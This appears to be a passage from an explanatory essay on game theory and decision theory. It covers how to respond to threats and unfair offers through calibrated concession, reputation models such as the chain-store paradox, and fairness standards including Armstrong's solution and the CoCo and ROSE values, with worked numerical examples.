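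Another commenter replied that either some agent stands to benefit if the target gives in, or none does. Whoever sent the messenger or the rock is the real threatener. An agent still counts as one if it turns itself into a rock for one encounter and collects the proceeds afterwards.

When a demand comes through a messenger, the target should use the sender's payoffs in the formula, not the messenger's. Suppose a supplier and a shop owner can gain $1,000 from a deal, and the supplier sends a salesman who is allowed to offer her only $300. The salesman gets the same fee whatever she says, so if she used his payoffs, she would conclude that she could not deter the offer. But the supplier would keep $700 instead of a fair $500. If she accepts slightly less than five times in seven, the supplier gets less than $500 on average. She does not need to know whether the salesman could have offered more.

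Samin's own response was that a sensible negotiator doesn't need such a messenger, because he can simply decide which terms he will accept. That is true when both sides reason well, but a negotiator would still gain by sending a messenger to a target who makes exceptions for messengers.

However, benefiting from a concession does not by itself make someone a threatener. If a landslide blocks a road, the owner of a nearby toll road benefits when drivers take his road instead, but he did not cause the landslide. Drivers should treat a blockage as a threat only if he caused it because he expected them to pay the toll.

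The threatener also doesn't have to be around afterwards to enjoy the benefit. The same commenter considered an agent whose only goal is to make the target pay, and which permanently disables itself to do so. He would treat it either as someone else's tool or as part of a hostile natural environment. But if the agent would not have disabled itself when it expected the target to refuse, a policy of refusing could have prevented the threat, so by Samin's reasoning the rule still applies.

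Targets who respond differently to threats and warnings also give people a reason to lie about which they are making. Suppose bandits demand part of a village's grain and say they will otherwise attack and take all of it. If the bandits would gain by attacking, the villagers do better to hand over the part demanded. If they would lose more in an attack than they could steal, the demand is a threat, and the villagers should refuse often enough to make such threats unprofitable. The bandits therefore want to appear eager to fight in either case.

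A threatener who has admitted to making a threat gains by exaggerating how much he would lose by carrying it out. He gains more if he can convince the target that he would lose nothing, because the target then treats the threat as a warning and gives in every time. The villagers should look for evidence that the bandits cannot easily fake, such as whether the bandits have attacked villages that had no chance to pay.

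The commenter who traced threats to their beneficiaries accepted that a smarter agent could probably deceive the target about all this, but considered it a problem about deception, not about LDT. Other theories do face the problem too, but a CDT agent needs to know only what will happen if she refuses, which is the same whether a boulder is rolling naturally or because someone pushed it. An LDT agent also needs to know why it is rolling, so a threatener can deceive her about one more thing.

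## Second offers and further victims

In the ultimatum game, a refusal ends the game and the proposer gets nothing, but in most real bargains he can make another offer or take the same demand to someone else. Either possibility raises *D*, his payoff after a refusal, and so lowers the probability with which a target can safely concede.

### The second offer

Suppose a proposer with $10 to divide first offers $1 and keeps $9 for himself. A responder who follows the one-shot rule accepts about 55.2% of the time. If she refuses, he offers an equal split and she takes it. He expects 0.552 × $9 + 0.448 × $5, or about $7.20, and she expects about $2.80, whereas an equal split at the start would have given each of them $5.

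He can do even better by lowering his demand gradually. A reader of Samin's post described this plan for the game with 12 jellychips. The proposer offers one chip, then two if the responder refuses, and so on until they agree. The table applies this plan to $10.

| Proposer's plan | He expects | She expects |
|---|---|---|
| Offer $5 at once | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Try to keep $9, then offer $5 | $7.21 | $2.79 |
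| Try to keep $9, then ask for $1 less after each refusal | $8.33 | $1.67 |
| Try to keep $9, then ask for one cent less after each refusal | $8.99 | $1.01 |

The last plan gets him nearly everything he first asked for, because each refusal costs him only a cent.

The reader suggested that a responder who has refused one unfair offer could commit to ignoring any further unfair offers. Samin replied that this does not stop the plan in the second row, where the only later offer is fair.

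The mistake is to treat *D* as zero. It should be the value to the proposer of everything that can follow a refusal. If he can still get $5 afterwards, an opening demand for $9 is unprofitable only if

9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) < 5,

which no probability above zero satisfies. In the general formula, *F* − *D* is zero, so the threshold is zero too. The responder has to refuse every unfair opening, however slightly unfair it is.

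If a refusal makes a later deal less likely but still possible, she can sometimes accept. Suppose the two still reach an equal split with probability *q* after a refusal. Then *D* is 5*q* dollars.

| Chance of a fair deal after a refusal (*q*) | Threshold for an offer of $4 | Threshold for an offer of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| 50% | 71.4% | 38.5% |
| 90% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

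The same thresholds apply if a second round is certain but the delay destroys part of the money. A delay that shrinks the $10 to $9, for example, has the same effect as a 90% chance of a fair deal.

By the same logic, Samin advises the responder always to refuse the first offer when the proposer is likely to improve it, and to explain her policy. She should tell him that a fair offer is in his interest, and that if he makes another unfair one and her random choice goes against him, he will get no more chances. Alternatively, she can refuse his early offers and make counteroffers that favour her until he will not improve his offer any further, and randomise only on that last offer.

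Both versions depend on the final offer being final. Suppose he says that $4 is final, she randomly refuses it, and he returns with $5. If her policy is to take the $5, then $4 was never a final offer, and her probability of accepting it should have been zero. To make the one-shot rule safe, she has to turn down the $5, even though it is fair and refusing it leaves both of them with nothing.

### When the better offer is honest

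The reader objected that a proposer may have a good reason to make a second offer. He may have tried his best alternative and found it worse than he expected, or either side may have learned something about the value of the goods. A responder who refuses to reopen talks loses these deals, but if he reopens them, he may not be able to tell new information from a bargaining tactic. The reader saw no strategy that allowed honest second offers without being exploitable, and nobody in the discussion supplied one.

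The used car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the buyer, so if no other car is available, dividing the gains equally gives a price of $6,500. If the buyer believes that a car in the next town would leave him $2,000 better off, he will pay at most $6,000 for this one, so he offers $5,500, halfway between $5,000 and $6,000. The owner refuses, the buyer finds that the other car has gone, and he comes back with an offer of $6,500. A buyer who knew all along that there was no other car could make the same two offers.

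The formula gives a partial answer. If honest reopenings are rare and outside the proposer's control, the responder can accept them and allow for them in *D*. A 10% chance of a fair deal after a refusal lowers the threshold for a $4 offer only from 83.3% to 81.8%. But if the proposer can stage a change of circumstances whenever he likes, *D* is $5 and the threshold is zero. The car's owner therefore needs evidence that the buyer cannot fake, such as a telephone call to the seller in the next town.

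Without such evidence, refusing every unfair opening loses the responder money, because some proposers will not return. If she applies the one-shot rule to $4 offers instead, on average she gains $3.33 from each proposer who would have left for good and loses 83 cents on each who would have come back with $5. She comes out ahead if fewer than four proposers would return for each one who would leave. For $1 offers, she comes out ahead only if more than four would leave for each one who would return. These proportions would soon change, because proposers who learned of her policy would have a reason to open low and return.

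### The next target

A proposer who is refused may also go to someone else. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the 2013 post that Samin credits with the idea behind the rule, Yudkowsky warns that an agent has to count the other side's costs and other opportunities. His example is a buyer of paperclips who accepts a smaller quantity at an unfairly low price, then goes next door and gets the same offer there.

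Suppose each paperclip is worth ten cents to the buyer and the fair price is six cents. If he buys 100 at that price, he gains $4. A shopkeeper might agree to sell only 50 at four cents each, reasoning that the buyer would then gain $3, less than he would from a fair deal. But if the shop next door does the same, the buyer gets his 100 paperclips and gains $6.

The effect on a target's policy depends on what the other targets do. Suppose a proposer who tries to keep $9 has one $10 deal to offer, first to Ann and then, if she refuses, to Beth.

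| Beth's policy | What he can get from Beth | Highest probability with which Ann can accept $1 |
|---|---|---|
| She is not available | $0 | just under 55.6% |
| She is available half the time and refuses unfair offers | $2.50 on average | just under 38.5% |
| She always refuses unfair offers | $5 | 0% |
| She follows the one-shot rule | $5 | 0% |
| She accepts anything | $9 | no policy of Ann's deters him |

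If Ann ignores Beth and both follow the one-shot rule, the proposer can demand $9 from Ann and, if she refuses, offer Beth a fair deal. His expected payoff is $7.21, the same as if he had made both offers to one person.

If Beth will accept any offer, Ann's refusal just sends him to Beth, so Ann may as well take the dollar. Beth could reason the same way about Ann, and then each woman's willingness to concede would justify the other's. Even if Beth is firm, Ann is tempted to accept $4, because otherwise Beth gets the deal and Ann gets nothing. Two LDT agents who know they reason alike can choose one policy for both and hold out for $5. Without some such link, he can play them off against each other.

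When there are many possible targets, the cost of finding another, *s*, protects each of them. Suppose everyone accepts a fair offer. A refused proposer can then get $5 − *s* elsewhere, so the threshold for accepting an offer of $1 is *s*/(*s* + 4). This is the earlier formula *c*/(*c* + *g*), with the cost of another search in place of the cost of a carried-out threat. If another search costs $1, each person can accept slightly less than one time in five. If it costs ten cents, the limit is about one time in 41.

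Carrying out a threat may help persuade the next target. Suing the shop owner costs the customer $2,000, but suppose each neighbour who hears of the suit then pays him an extra $500. The owner's threshold falls from 80% to 75% with one such neighbour and to 50% with three. With four, the suit costs him nothing overall, and she cannot safely pay at all. With more than four, her refusal alone may not deter him, just as one taxpayer's refusal may not deter a government that prosecutes to set an example for others.

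### Taking turns to make offers

Standard game theory has its own explanation of why a responder would refuse a low first offer. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed bargaining in which two players take turns proposing a division until one accepts. Each dollar is worth less to them the later they agree.

Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of the $10 by 10% for both players, and whoever proposes keeps *x*. If the responder refuses, she becomes the proposer and can keep *x* one round later, which is worth 0.9*x* to her now. She accepts only if 10 − *x* is at least 0.9*x*. The proposer asks for the most she will accept, which gives *x* = 10/1.9, or about $5.26. The responder gets about $4.74, and they agree immediately.

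This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. The split approaches an equal one as delay destroys less of the money, and the game becomes the ultimatum game if delay destroys all of it. A CDT responder who faces a demand for $9 refuses it because she expects to do better on her own turn. Her refusal is credible without a commitment, a reputation or any prediction of her reasoning.

However, an impatient player can do badly. If each round of delay costs the responder 20% and the proposer 10%, the proposer can open by keeping about $7.14. A CDT agent would accept this, while an LDT agent who considered $5 fair despite the difference in patience would resist.

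The CDT responder also needs to be able to make offers herself. Suppose only the proposer can make offers, each round of delay reduces payoffs by 10%, and *m* is the most she could get in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Waiting for *m* is worth at most 0.9*m* now, so she would accept anything above that, and the proposer would never offer more. So *m* can be no higher than 0.9*m*, which is possible only if *m* is zero. She is therefore as badly off with repeated offers from the proposer as with a single offer.

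Rubinstein's clear answer also depends on little happening while the players disagree. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) have the players play another game during a disagreement, which determines their payoffs until they agree. The bargaining can then have many subgame-perfect equilibria, so standard theory may not predict a single outcome when each side can hurt the other during the talks.

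### The chain-store paradox

Refusing one threatener can also discourage the next, but this is surprisingly hard to derive from standard assumptions. Suppose a chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide one after another whether to enter, and each sees what happened to the earlier ones. If a competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the store gets 5. If it enters and the store shares the market, each gets 2. If it enters and the store starts a price war, each gets 0.

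The store is much like a shop owner who faces 20 customers in turn. Sharing the market corresponds to paying, and a price war corresponds to refusing and being sued. Fighting early entrants to keep later ones away seems sensible. If the store deters 17 competitors and shares with the last three, it gets 91, compared with 40 for sharing every time. Even if it has to fight ten competitors before the next seven stay out, it gets 41.

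Backward induction rules this out. In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market. The 20th competitor knows this and enters whatever happened before. A price war in the 19th town therefore cannot deter anyone, so the store shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called this a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning. He thought explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality.

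If the store followed LDT and its competitors could predict it, the argument would fail at its first step. The store would follow its policy even in the last town, so the 20th competitor would have no reason to expect a share. By the general formula, with *F* = 1, *G* = 2 and *D* = 0, the store could share the market slightly less than half the time without making entry worthwhile. It would get 100 if every competitor stayed out.

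### Reputation without logical decision theory

The economist Rosenthal blamed the paradox on the assumption that everyone knows everything about the game. He proposed that each player assign probabilities to what the others will do. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept the methods of game theory but added a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing. A "weak" store has ordinary payoffs, and only the store knows which type it is.

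In their version, an entrant gets nothing if it stays out. If it enters, it gets *b* if the store shares and *b* − 1 if the store fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. It therefore stays out when the chance of sharing is below 1 − *b*, which is the threshold for calibrated concession. A weak store loses 1 by fighting, gets nothing by sharing and gains more than 1 whenever an entrant stays out.

Kreps and Wilson work through a case in which *b* is one half and the entrants initially see a 10% chance that the store is strong. A strong store always fights, so sharing even once proves that the store is weak, and everyone enters from then on. A weak store therefore fights any early entrant to hide its weakness. The entrants expect this, so they stay out as long as at least four of them remain.

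With three entrants left, a 10% suspicion that the store is strong no longer deters the next one, which enters. A weak store now fights with probability one third and a strong store always fights, so the overall chance of a fight is 40%. If the store fights, the suspicion rises to 25%, because strong stores account for a quarter of the fights. The next entrant is then indifferent between entering and staying out, because the store would share exactly half the time.

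A CDT agent with a reputation to protect may concede at the calibrated threshold. The weak store is willing to randomise because it expects the same total payoff from either act, as in the mixed equilibrium in Chicken.

With *b* at one half, even a one-in-1,000 chance that the store is strong keeps entrants out while more than ten remain. The same equilibrium holds if a single entrant keeps coming back. A shop owner could similarly deter customers who thought there was a small chance that she was too proud to pay. Since each refusal costs her $1,500 more than paying and each deterred customer saves her only $500, she would need a longer series of customers than the store does to make refusing worthwhile. Kreps and Wilson find the same basic pattern in such cases, though play near the end is more complicated.

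Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, get a similar result when fighting is always costly to a store that chooses freely. Their entrants merely suspect that the store is following a simple rule, such as always fighting. Even as this suspicion approaches zero, the chance that fighting would deter later entrants does not shrink to zero, though fights become very rare. Some entrants may come in even when a fight is certain, like the stubborn threateners in earlier examples. The prospect of a fight deters the others if it lowers their return from entering below what they could get elsewhere, so the entrants' outside opportunities matter here as well.

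Kreps and Wilson report Milgrom's observation that the store may fight early entrants even if every entrant knows that it is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. The store fights to preserve those doubts. Selten's argument requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the payoffs, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on.

These models weaken the case for LDT where threats are repeated and other people can see the results. But the reputation explanation depends on what the entrants suspect about the store. Kreps and Wilson believed, but had not proved, that choosing the right small uncertainty could produce almost any result. For example, reputation stops working if entrants instead think there is a small chance that the store can bind itself in advance, and they sometimes misread whether it has.

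A reputation of this kind also works better for always refusing than for conceding with a calibrated probability. If customers avoid the shop owner only because they suspect that she never pays, her first payment proves them wrong, and everyone after that demands $500. To concede at random, she needs customers to know how likely she is to pay, either from published statistics or from understanding how she decides.

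The customers may have reputations to protect as well. Kreps and Wilson consider one entrant who meets the same store repeatedly and may be the kind that enters even when a fight is certain. A weak entrant then has a reason to keep entering, and a weak store to keep fighting. Each holds on because the other has a small chance of giving in every round, and the gain if it does is large. Both lose money until one yields, even if each was almost certain at the start that the other was weak. This does not happen when the store faces a series of entrants who each play only once, because they have little to gain from seeming tough.

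## Two agents with different ideas of a fair split

Calibrated concession requires the target to know what a fair deal would be, but each side may honestly think the other is asking for too much. If both flatly refuse, they never reach a deal.

### Bargains that both sides consider unfair

Yudkowsky's 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, examines the problem using four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both agents get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agents can read each other's source code, which lets them make binding agreements. Without an agreement, they defect in every round, for total payoffs of (8, 8). If they always cooperate, they get (12, 12).

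Suppose one agent treats (12, 12) as the fair point. Its partner will cooperate in only three rounds and wants the agent to cooperate in all four, which would give them (9, 14). The agent would get 9 by accepting and only 8 by refusing, but it should refuse, because otherwise everyone who read its code would make the same demand.

Now suppose the partner honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair and that (12, 12) favours the agent too much. The agent should refuse (11, 13) as well, because accepting it would reward others for adopting standards that favour themselves. (The numbers are slightly off, since a partner can get at most about 12.67 in this game when the agent gets 11, but the argument doesn't depend on them.)

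However, the agent can accept (10, 11). The partner then gets 11, less than the 12 the agent thinks is fair, and the agent gets 10, less than the 11 the partner thinks is fair. Neither profits from its own idea of fairness, and both get more than 8.

In general, an agent accepts an unfair bargain only if both sides get less than they would at what it considers the fair point. It can prepare a list of bargains that get steadily worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), and refuse to deal at all beyond some point. The partner prepares its own list, starting from its own fair point, and they settle where the lists meet. An agent with a more selfish standard does worse against a given partner, while one with a looser standard attracts people who exploit it.

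### What honest disagreement costs

Suppose Carol and Dan are dividing $10. Carol thinks an equal split is fair, while Dan honestly thinks he deserves $6. Each proposes the split they consider fair and uses the calibrated rule to respond to the other's proposals.

If Dan proposes, Carol accepts his offer of $4 slightly less than five times in six. If Carol proposes, she asks for $5. Dan thinks she deserves only $4, so he accepts slightly less than four times in five. The table gives their expected payoffs at these thresholds. It also covers the case where Dan thinks he deserves $8.

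| How they settle | Carol and Dan get, if he thinks he deserves $6 | Lost | Carol and Dan get, if he thinks he deserves $8 | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal by both | $0 and $0 | $10.00 | $0 and $0 | $10.00 |
| Calibrated rule, Dan proposes | $3.33 and $5.00 | $1.67 | $1.25 and $5.00 | $3.75 |
| Calibrated rule, Carol proposes | $4.00 and $4.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 and $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Armstrong's solution | $4.00 and $5.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 and $5.00 | $3.00 |

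The calibrated rule therefore handles small disagreements fairly cheaply, but larger ones can cost more than half the money.

The last row shows a solution that the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Each side receives what the other thinks it deserves. Dan gets the $5 that Carol thinks he should have, and Carol gets the $4 that Dan thinks she should have. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example the result is (11, 12), which is better for both agents than (10, 11).

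Armstrong's solution wastes less because it destroys only the money in dispute. Carol and Dan agree that she should have at least $4 and he should have at least $5, so they disagree about a single dollar. A refusal in the ultimatum game destroys all $10. But Armstrong's solution requires a way to give up part of the money, which the ultimatum game does not allow.

They could also split the disputed dollar evenly, giving Dan $5.50 and Carol $4.50. *Compromises and Fairness* (Räikkä 2024) defends splitting the difference as one kind of fairness, against the objection that someone's false belief about her fair share does not change what that share is. But as a policy for dealing with strangers, it rewards exaggeration. If Dan claimed $8 instead of $6, he would get $6.50 instead of $5.50.

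### No reason to be generous

Under Armstrong's solution, Dan gets $5 whether he claims $5, $6 or the whole $10, so he neither gains nor loses by exaggerating. His claim affects only what Carol gets.

One commenter objected that this makes Carol's payoff depend on a choice Dan is indifferent to. The commenter imagined "pirates", agents who care first about their own payoff and break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other side. A pirate would claim all $10, get $5 and leave Carol with nothing. The same problem arises in the ultimatum game when the responder accepts exactly at the threshold.

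Carol can solve this with a small penalty. For every dollar she falls short of $5, she takes two cents off the most she will let Dan have. A pirate who claims everything now gets $4.90 instead of $5, so he prefers to be fair. The penalty also deters someone with a mild taste for hurting others. If Dan would pay up to a cent to cost Carol a dollar, her $5 loss would be worth five cents to him, but the penalty would cost him ten.

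If Dan honestly thinks he deserves $6 and applies the same penalty to Carol, he gets about $4.98 and she gets about $3.98. Together they lose $1.04, only slightly more than under Armstrong's solution.

Another commenter described Armstrong's solution as the special case of Yudkowsky's proposal in which the penalty is zero. A larger penalty gives people more reason to accept the agent's standard, but both sides lose more when they honestly disagree. The right penalty also depends on whom the agent expects to meet. With a penalty of two cents a dollar, Dan would gain by claiming $6 if more than about one person in 51 would give it to him.

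Without a penalty, Dan can also threaten to claim everything unless Carol agrees that he deserves $6. He would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, so by the general formula she can never safely give in. Armstrong acknowledged that blackmail is possible if the two can negotiate over their standards. He replied that every system has this weakness, including one that picks a player at random to decide everything, because that player can promise to be kinder or crueller depending on what the other promises.

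### A formal version

*Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 series of forum posts, formalizes Yudkowsky's proposal for any number of players. Each player has a "fair set" of all the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited, which may include outcomes in which it exploits others. The players choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in every player's fair set, meaning that none of the others is better for one player without being worse for another.

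This procedure would fail if the fair sets had no outcome in common. To prevent that, each player must have a response that leaves it unexploited whatever the others do, and these responses must not change abruptly when the others' behaviour changes slightly. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one outcome is acceptable to everyone.

The post's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player chooses a probability of cooperating. A player's payoff is twice the other's probability minus its own, so both get 1 if they always cooperate and 0 if they never do. Each player thinks it is fair for it to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For each unit its payoff falls below 1.1, it lowers the maximum payoff it will allow the other by 0.1.

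If both end up with the same payoff *u*, the best they can do satisfies

*u* = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − *u*),

which gives *u* = 0.69/0.9, or about 0.77. Each player has asked for more than its equal share, and both get about 23% less than they would by always cooperating. Armstrong's solution would give them 0.8 each.

Fair sets do not always determine the result. In another example, the first player considers an outcome fair whenever it cooperates, and the second objects only to getting less than the first. The first player must therefore cooperate fully, and the second is then satisfied whether or not it cooperates. The result could be anything from (1, 1) to (−1, 2), depending on how the players choose among the Pareto optimal outcomes.

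### Revising the fair point

If others keep refusing an agent's proposals, the agent may have the wrong idea of fairness, as the children in *planecrash* discover. But an agent that changes its idea of fairness whenever someone refuses gives others a reason to refuse.

Suppose Carol and Dan play 100 times, with Dan proposing each time. Carol starts by thinking she deserves $5, but lowers that amount by ten cents whenever Dan demands more than she considers fair. Dan demands $6 every time. After ten games Carol thinks $4 is fair and always accepts it. Over the 100 games Dan gets about $94 more than he would have by offering equal splits, almost all of it at Carol's expense.

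A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that any agent who adjusts its standard to other people's would be exploitable in this way. Another replied that it depends on how the agent adjusts. An agent could demand a larger share from people who give in to this tactic and refuse to accept a smaller one when others try it. That protects the agent but doesn't help it discover that it has been asking for too much.

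Carol can learn more safely from evidence that the other side cannot easily produce for its own benefit. If Dan shows her that he did more of the work, she can revise her fair point regardless of how many offers he has refused. Strangers' demands are also better evidence than Dan's if she meets each stranger only once, because none of them will benefit if she changes her fair point. This doesn't hold if the strangers act together, as members of a buyers' association might, or if they are LDT agents who each expect the others to reason the same way.

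Carol can also ask whether people apply their standard when it costs them money. Suppose almost everyone thinks that the proposer deserves $6, whoever the proposer is. If Carol insists on an equal split, she averages $3.33 when she responds and $5 when she proposes. She should adopt the common standard instead, which would get her $4 and $6 in those roles. She would lose almost nothing against the few people who still favour equal splits, because they would accept her offers of $4 slightly less than five times in six, leaving her an average of just under $5.

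Now suppose people instead think Carol deserves only $4 whether she proposes or responds. She could still raise her payoff as a responder from $3.33 to $4 by agreeing with them. But this standard always benefits the people who hold it, so her agreement would reward them for adopting it. Her immediate gain from giving in is 67 cents in both cases, so she cannot decide based on that gain alone.

### How a weapon can make a demand look fair

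Yudkowsky asks the reader to assume a "magical" solution that supplies the fair point, partly because utilities have no common scale. Doubling all of one agent's utilities doesn't change its preferences, but it turns (12, 12) into (24, 12), which no longer looks equal.

Game theorists have proposed several standards for a fair split. In 1950, John Nash suggested an influential one: two bargainers should maximize the product of their gains over what they would get if talks failed. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended this to situations in which the players can make threats. Before bargaining, each player chooses what it will do if talks fail, knowing that these choices will affect the agreement.

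*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates these ideas with two hot-dog vendors, here called Rosa and Sam. Each day the beach has 200 customers and the airport has 80. Rosa earns $3 per customer and Sam earns $1. If they go to the same place, they share the customers equally. Each cell lists Rosa's earnings first.

| | Sam at the airport | Sam at the beach |
|---|---|---|
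| Rosa at the airport | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
| Rosa at the beach | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $400 between them. They would earn $680 if Sam went to the airport, so Rosa has reason to pay him to go. Nash's 1953 solution gives each of them what they would get if talks failed, plus half the gains from agreeing. They gain $280 by agreeing, so Rosa ends up with $440 and Sam with $240.

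When players can pay each other, the other major solutions give the same answer, which Kalai and Kalai call the cooperative-competitive, or CoCo, value. They calculate it by splitting the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each player gets half of their highest possible combined earnings, or $340. In the competitive part, each player gets half the difference between their own earnings and the other's. Both go to the beach here, so Rosa gains $100 and Sam loses $100. Adding the two parts again gives Rosa $440 and Sam $240.

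The competitive part rewards Sam for being able to hurt Rosa. Suppose he acquires a weapon that can destroy $200 of her earnings wherever she goes, at no cost to himself. If talks failed, each would now end up with $100. Agreeing would gain them another $480 in total, which they split equally, so each gets $340. Sam has gained $100 from a weapon he never uses. With a weapon that could destroy $1,000, he would get $740, more than the two of them can earn together, and Rosa would lose $60.

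*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* points out that, in general, each dollar of harm a player can threaten raises its share by 50 cents. Sam would gain $75 from having a weapon that could destroy $200, even if firing it would cost him $50.

Rosa could get a weapon too. Suppose each vendor can pay $60 a day to rent one that destroys $200. Whatever the other does, renting a weapon raises a vendor's share by $100 and costs only $60, so both rent one. The weapons' effects cancel out, and the vendors end up with $380 and $180, each $60 less than if neither had a weapon.

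Calibrated concession does not help Rosa if she uses the CoCo value as her fair point. Suppose Sam demands $340 and says that he will otherwise fire the weapon and go to the beach. If Rosa still thinks $240 is fair for him, he risks $140 to gain $100, so she can agree slightly less than 58% of the time. But if she recalculates the CoCo value after he gets the weapon, she now considers $340 his fair share and agrees every time, so the threat succeeds.

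The CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies five conditions listed by Kalai and Kalai. The trouble comes from the condition that an additional strategy can never lower a player's value. Kalai and Kalai find this natural for an arbitrator, who should not punish players for revealing more options. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* gives the counterexample of a driver in Chicken whose car has no steering wheel. A sensible opponent swerves. If the driver could steer, the opponent would expect him to swerve sometimes, so the additional option would make him worse off.

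The same post compares a weapon that a player chooses to fire with one that nature forces him to fire. A target may be willing to pay a lot to someone who cannot avoid harming her, just as a driver swerves to avoid a natural boulder. That does not mean she should pay someone who could have chosen not to harm her.

The post suggests replacing the worst threats with more realistic ones. The players would divide the gains equally, starting from an outcome in which each does what is best for itself given what the other does. If firing the weapon cost Sam even a cent, he would not fire it after talks failed, so the vendors would return to $440 and $240.

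In Chicken, however, this does not determine which split is fair. The coin toss and the two outcomes in which only one driver swerves all qualify as starting points. Each already gives the drivers the highest possible total, so there is no further gain to divide, and the "fair" result could be (2, 2), (5, −1) or (−1, 5).

A commenter also objected that an LDT agent could choose a policy of going straight even if that was not its best response. Players would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining, too. If Sam came to enjoy damaging Rosa's stall, firing the weapon would be his best response and count in his favour.

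### The ROSE value

In 2022 the pseudonymous forum writer Diffractor proposed another standard, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. It is easiest to understand when one player can act and the other can only pay.

Suppose Dan owns a hall next to Carol's house. A rock concert would be worth $40 to him and $10 to her, while a quiet recital would be worth $30 to him and $60 to her. He could also sound a siren all night, which would bring him nothing and cost her $100. The recital has the highest combined value, at $90.

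Under the ROSE value, Carol pays Dan $10, which is just enough to make the recital as good for him as his favourite option. He gets $40 and she gets $50. The siren makes a large difference to the split under the CoCo value, but none under the ROSE value, because Dan would not choose it for its own sake.

| Dan's options | CoCo value: Dan, Carol | ROSE value: Dan, Carol |
|---|---|---|
| Concert or recital | $60, $30 | $40, $50 |
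| Also a siren that costs Carol $100 | $95, −$5 | $40, $50 |
| Also a siren that costs Carol $200 | $145, −$55 | $40, $50 |

Starting from the concert and dividing the $40 gain equally would give Dan $60 and Carol $30. This might seem fairer, but it would give Dan a reason to look for harmful things that he slightly enjoyed. Suppose he could also hold an event worth $40.01 to him and −$30 to her. This would become his favourite option, and dividing the gains from there equally would give him about $80 and her about $10. She would lose about $20 because he preferred the event to the concert by one cent. Under the ROSE value, adding the event would get him one cent more.

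Diffractor proves that in this one-sided case the ROSE value is the only solution that meets five conditions. The players should not waste money, and neither should get less than they can guarantee on their own. Duplicate options should not matter, losing options should never help Dan, and the power to destroy payoffs at no cost should not affect the result. With the figures above, the proof works as follows:

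1. Suppose Dan can only hold the recital or press a button that gives him $40 and Carol $50. He can guarantee himself $40, she is certain of at least $50, and the total is at most $90, so these must be their payoffs.
2. Let Dan destroy any amount of either player's payoff. By assumption, this changes nothing.
3. Add the concert and the siren. Dan could already produce the same payoffs by pressing the button and destroying some of the money, so this changes nothing either.
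4. Remove the button and the power to destroy. Dan cannot gain by losing options, but he can still guarantee himself $40 by holding the concert. He therefore gets exactly $40, and Carol gets the remaining $50.

The result can be harsh on the player who acts. One reader gave the example of a baker who can either sell a loaf he has already baked or throw it away. By this standard, a customer owes him only a cent. To cover his costs, he has to agree on a price before he bakes, and even then he makes only a cent of profit.

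When both players can act, the ROSE value is the average of the results of two imagined negotiations, one led by each player. The leader chooses a strategy and gives the other player just enough to respond in the way that benefits the leader most. The other player then proposes the outcome with the highest total payoff, gives the leader what it would have received under its own plan, and keeps the rest.

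If Rosa leads, she goes to the beach. Sam would earn $100 by joining her, so she pays him $20 to earn $80 at the airport instead. She gets $580 and he gets $100. If Sam leads, he goes to the beach. Rosa would earn $300 by joining him and $240 at the airport, so he could pay her $60 to stay away and keep $140 of his $200. She proposes instead to pay him $60 to go to the airport, which leaves him with the same $140 and her with $540. Averaging the two negotiations gives Rosa $560 and Sam $120.

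This is much worse for Sam than the CoCo value, even without weapons. He adds $280 to their combined earnings by going to the airport, but ends up only $20 better off than if they had not agreed.

Armstrong's solution gives the same result. Suppose Rosa considers the first negotiation fair and Sam considers the second fair. If each receives what the other thinks fair, Rosa gets $540 and Sam gets $100. Dividing the remaining $40 equally gives them $560 and $120. Splitting the difference is safer here than it was for Carol and Dan because the vendors cannot simply exaggerate their claims. Those claims depend on what each could earn, though the vendors can still try to change the game itself.

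### Threats with conditions

A weapon that hurts Rosa wherever she goes does not change her ROSE value. If Sam uses it while he leads, it lowers her earnings at the beach and the airport by the same amount. He still has to pay her $60 to choose the airport, so he gains nothing by using it.

But suppose the weapon destroys $200 of Rosa's earnings only if she goes to the beach. If Sam leads and goes there, she would earn $100 by joining him and $240 at the airport. She stays away without being paid, so he gets $200 instead of $140. The negotiation led by Rosa does not change, so on average he gets $150 instead of $120.

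| Sam's weapon | CoCo value: Rosa, Sam | ROSE value: Rosa, Sam |
|---|---|---|
| None | $440, $240 | $560, $120 |
| Destroys $200 wherever Rosa goes | $340, $340 | $560, $120 |
| Destroys $200 only if she goes to the beach | $360, $320 | $530, $150 |

Under the ROSE value, Sam gains much less from this weapon, and a more powerful one would not help him. A weapon that destroyed only $60 at the beach would already keep Rosa away. Diffractor accepts that such threats still benefit the threatener, but observes that the benefit depends on how much he can get the target to do for him, not on how badly he can hurt her.

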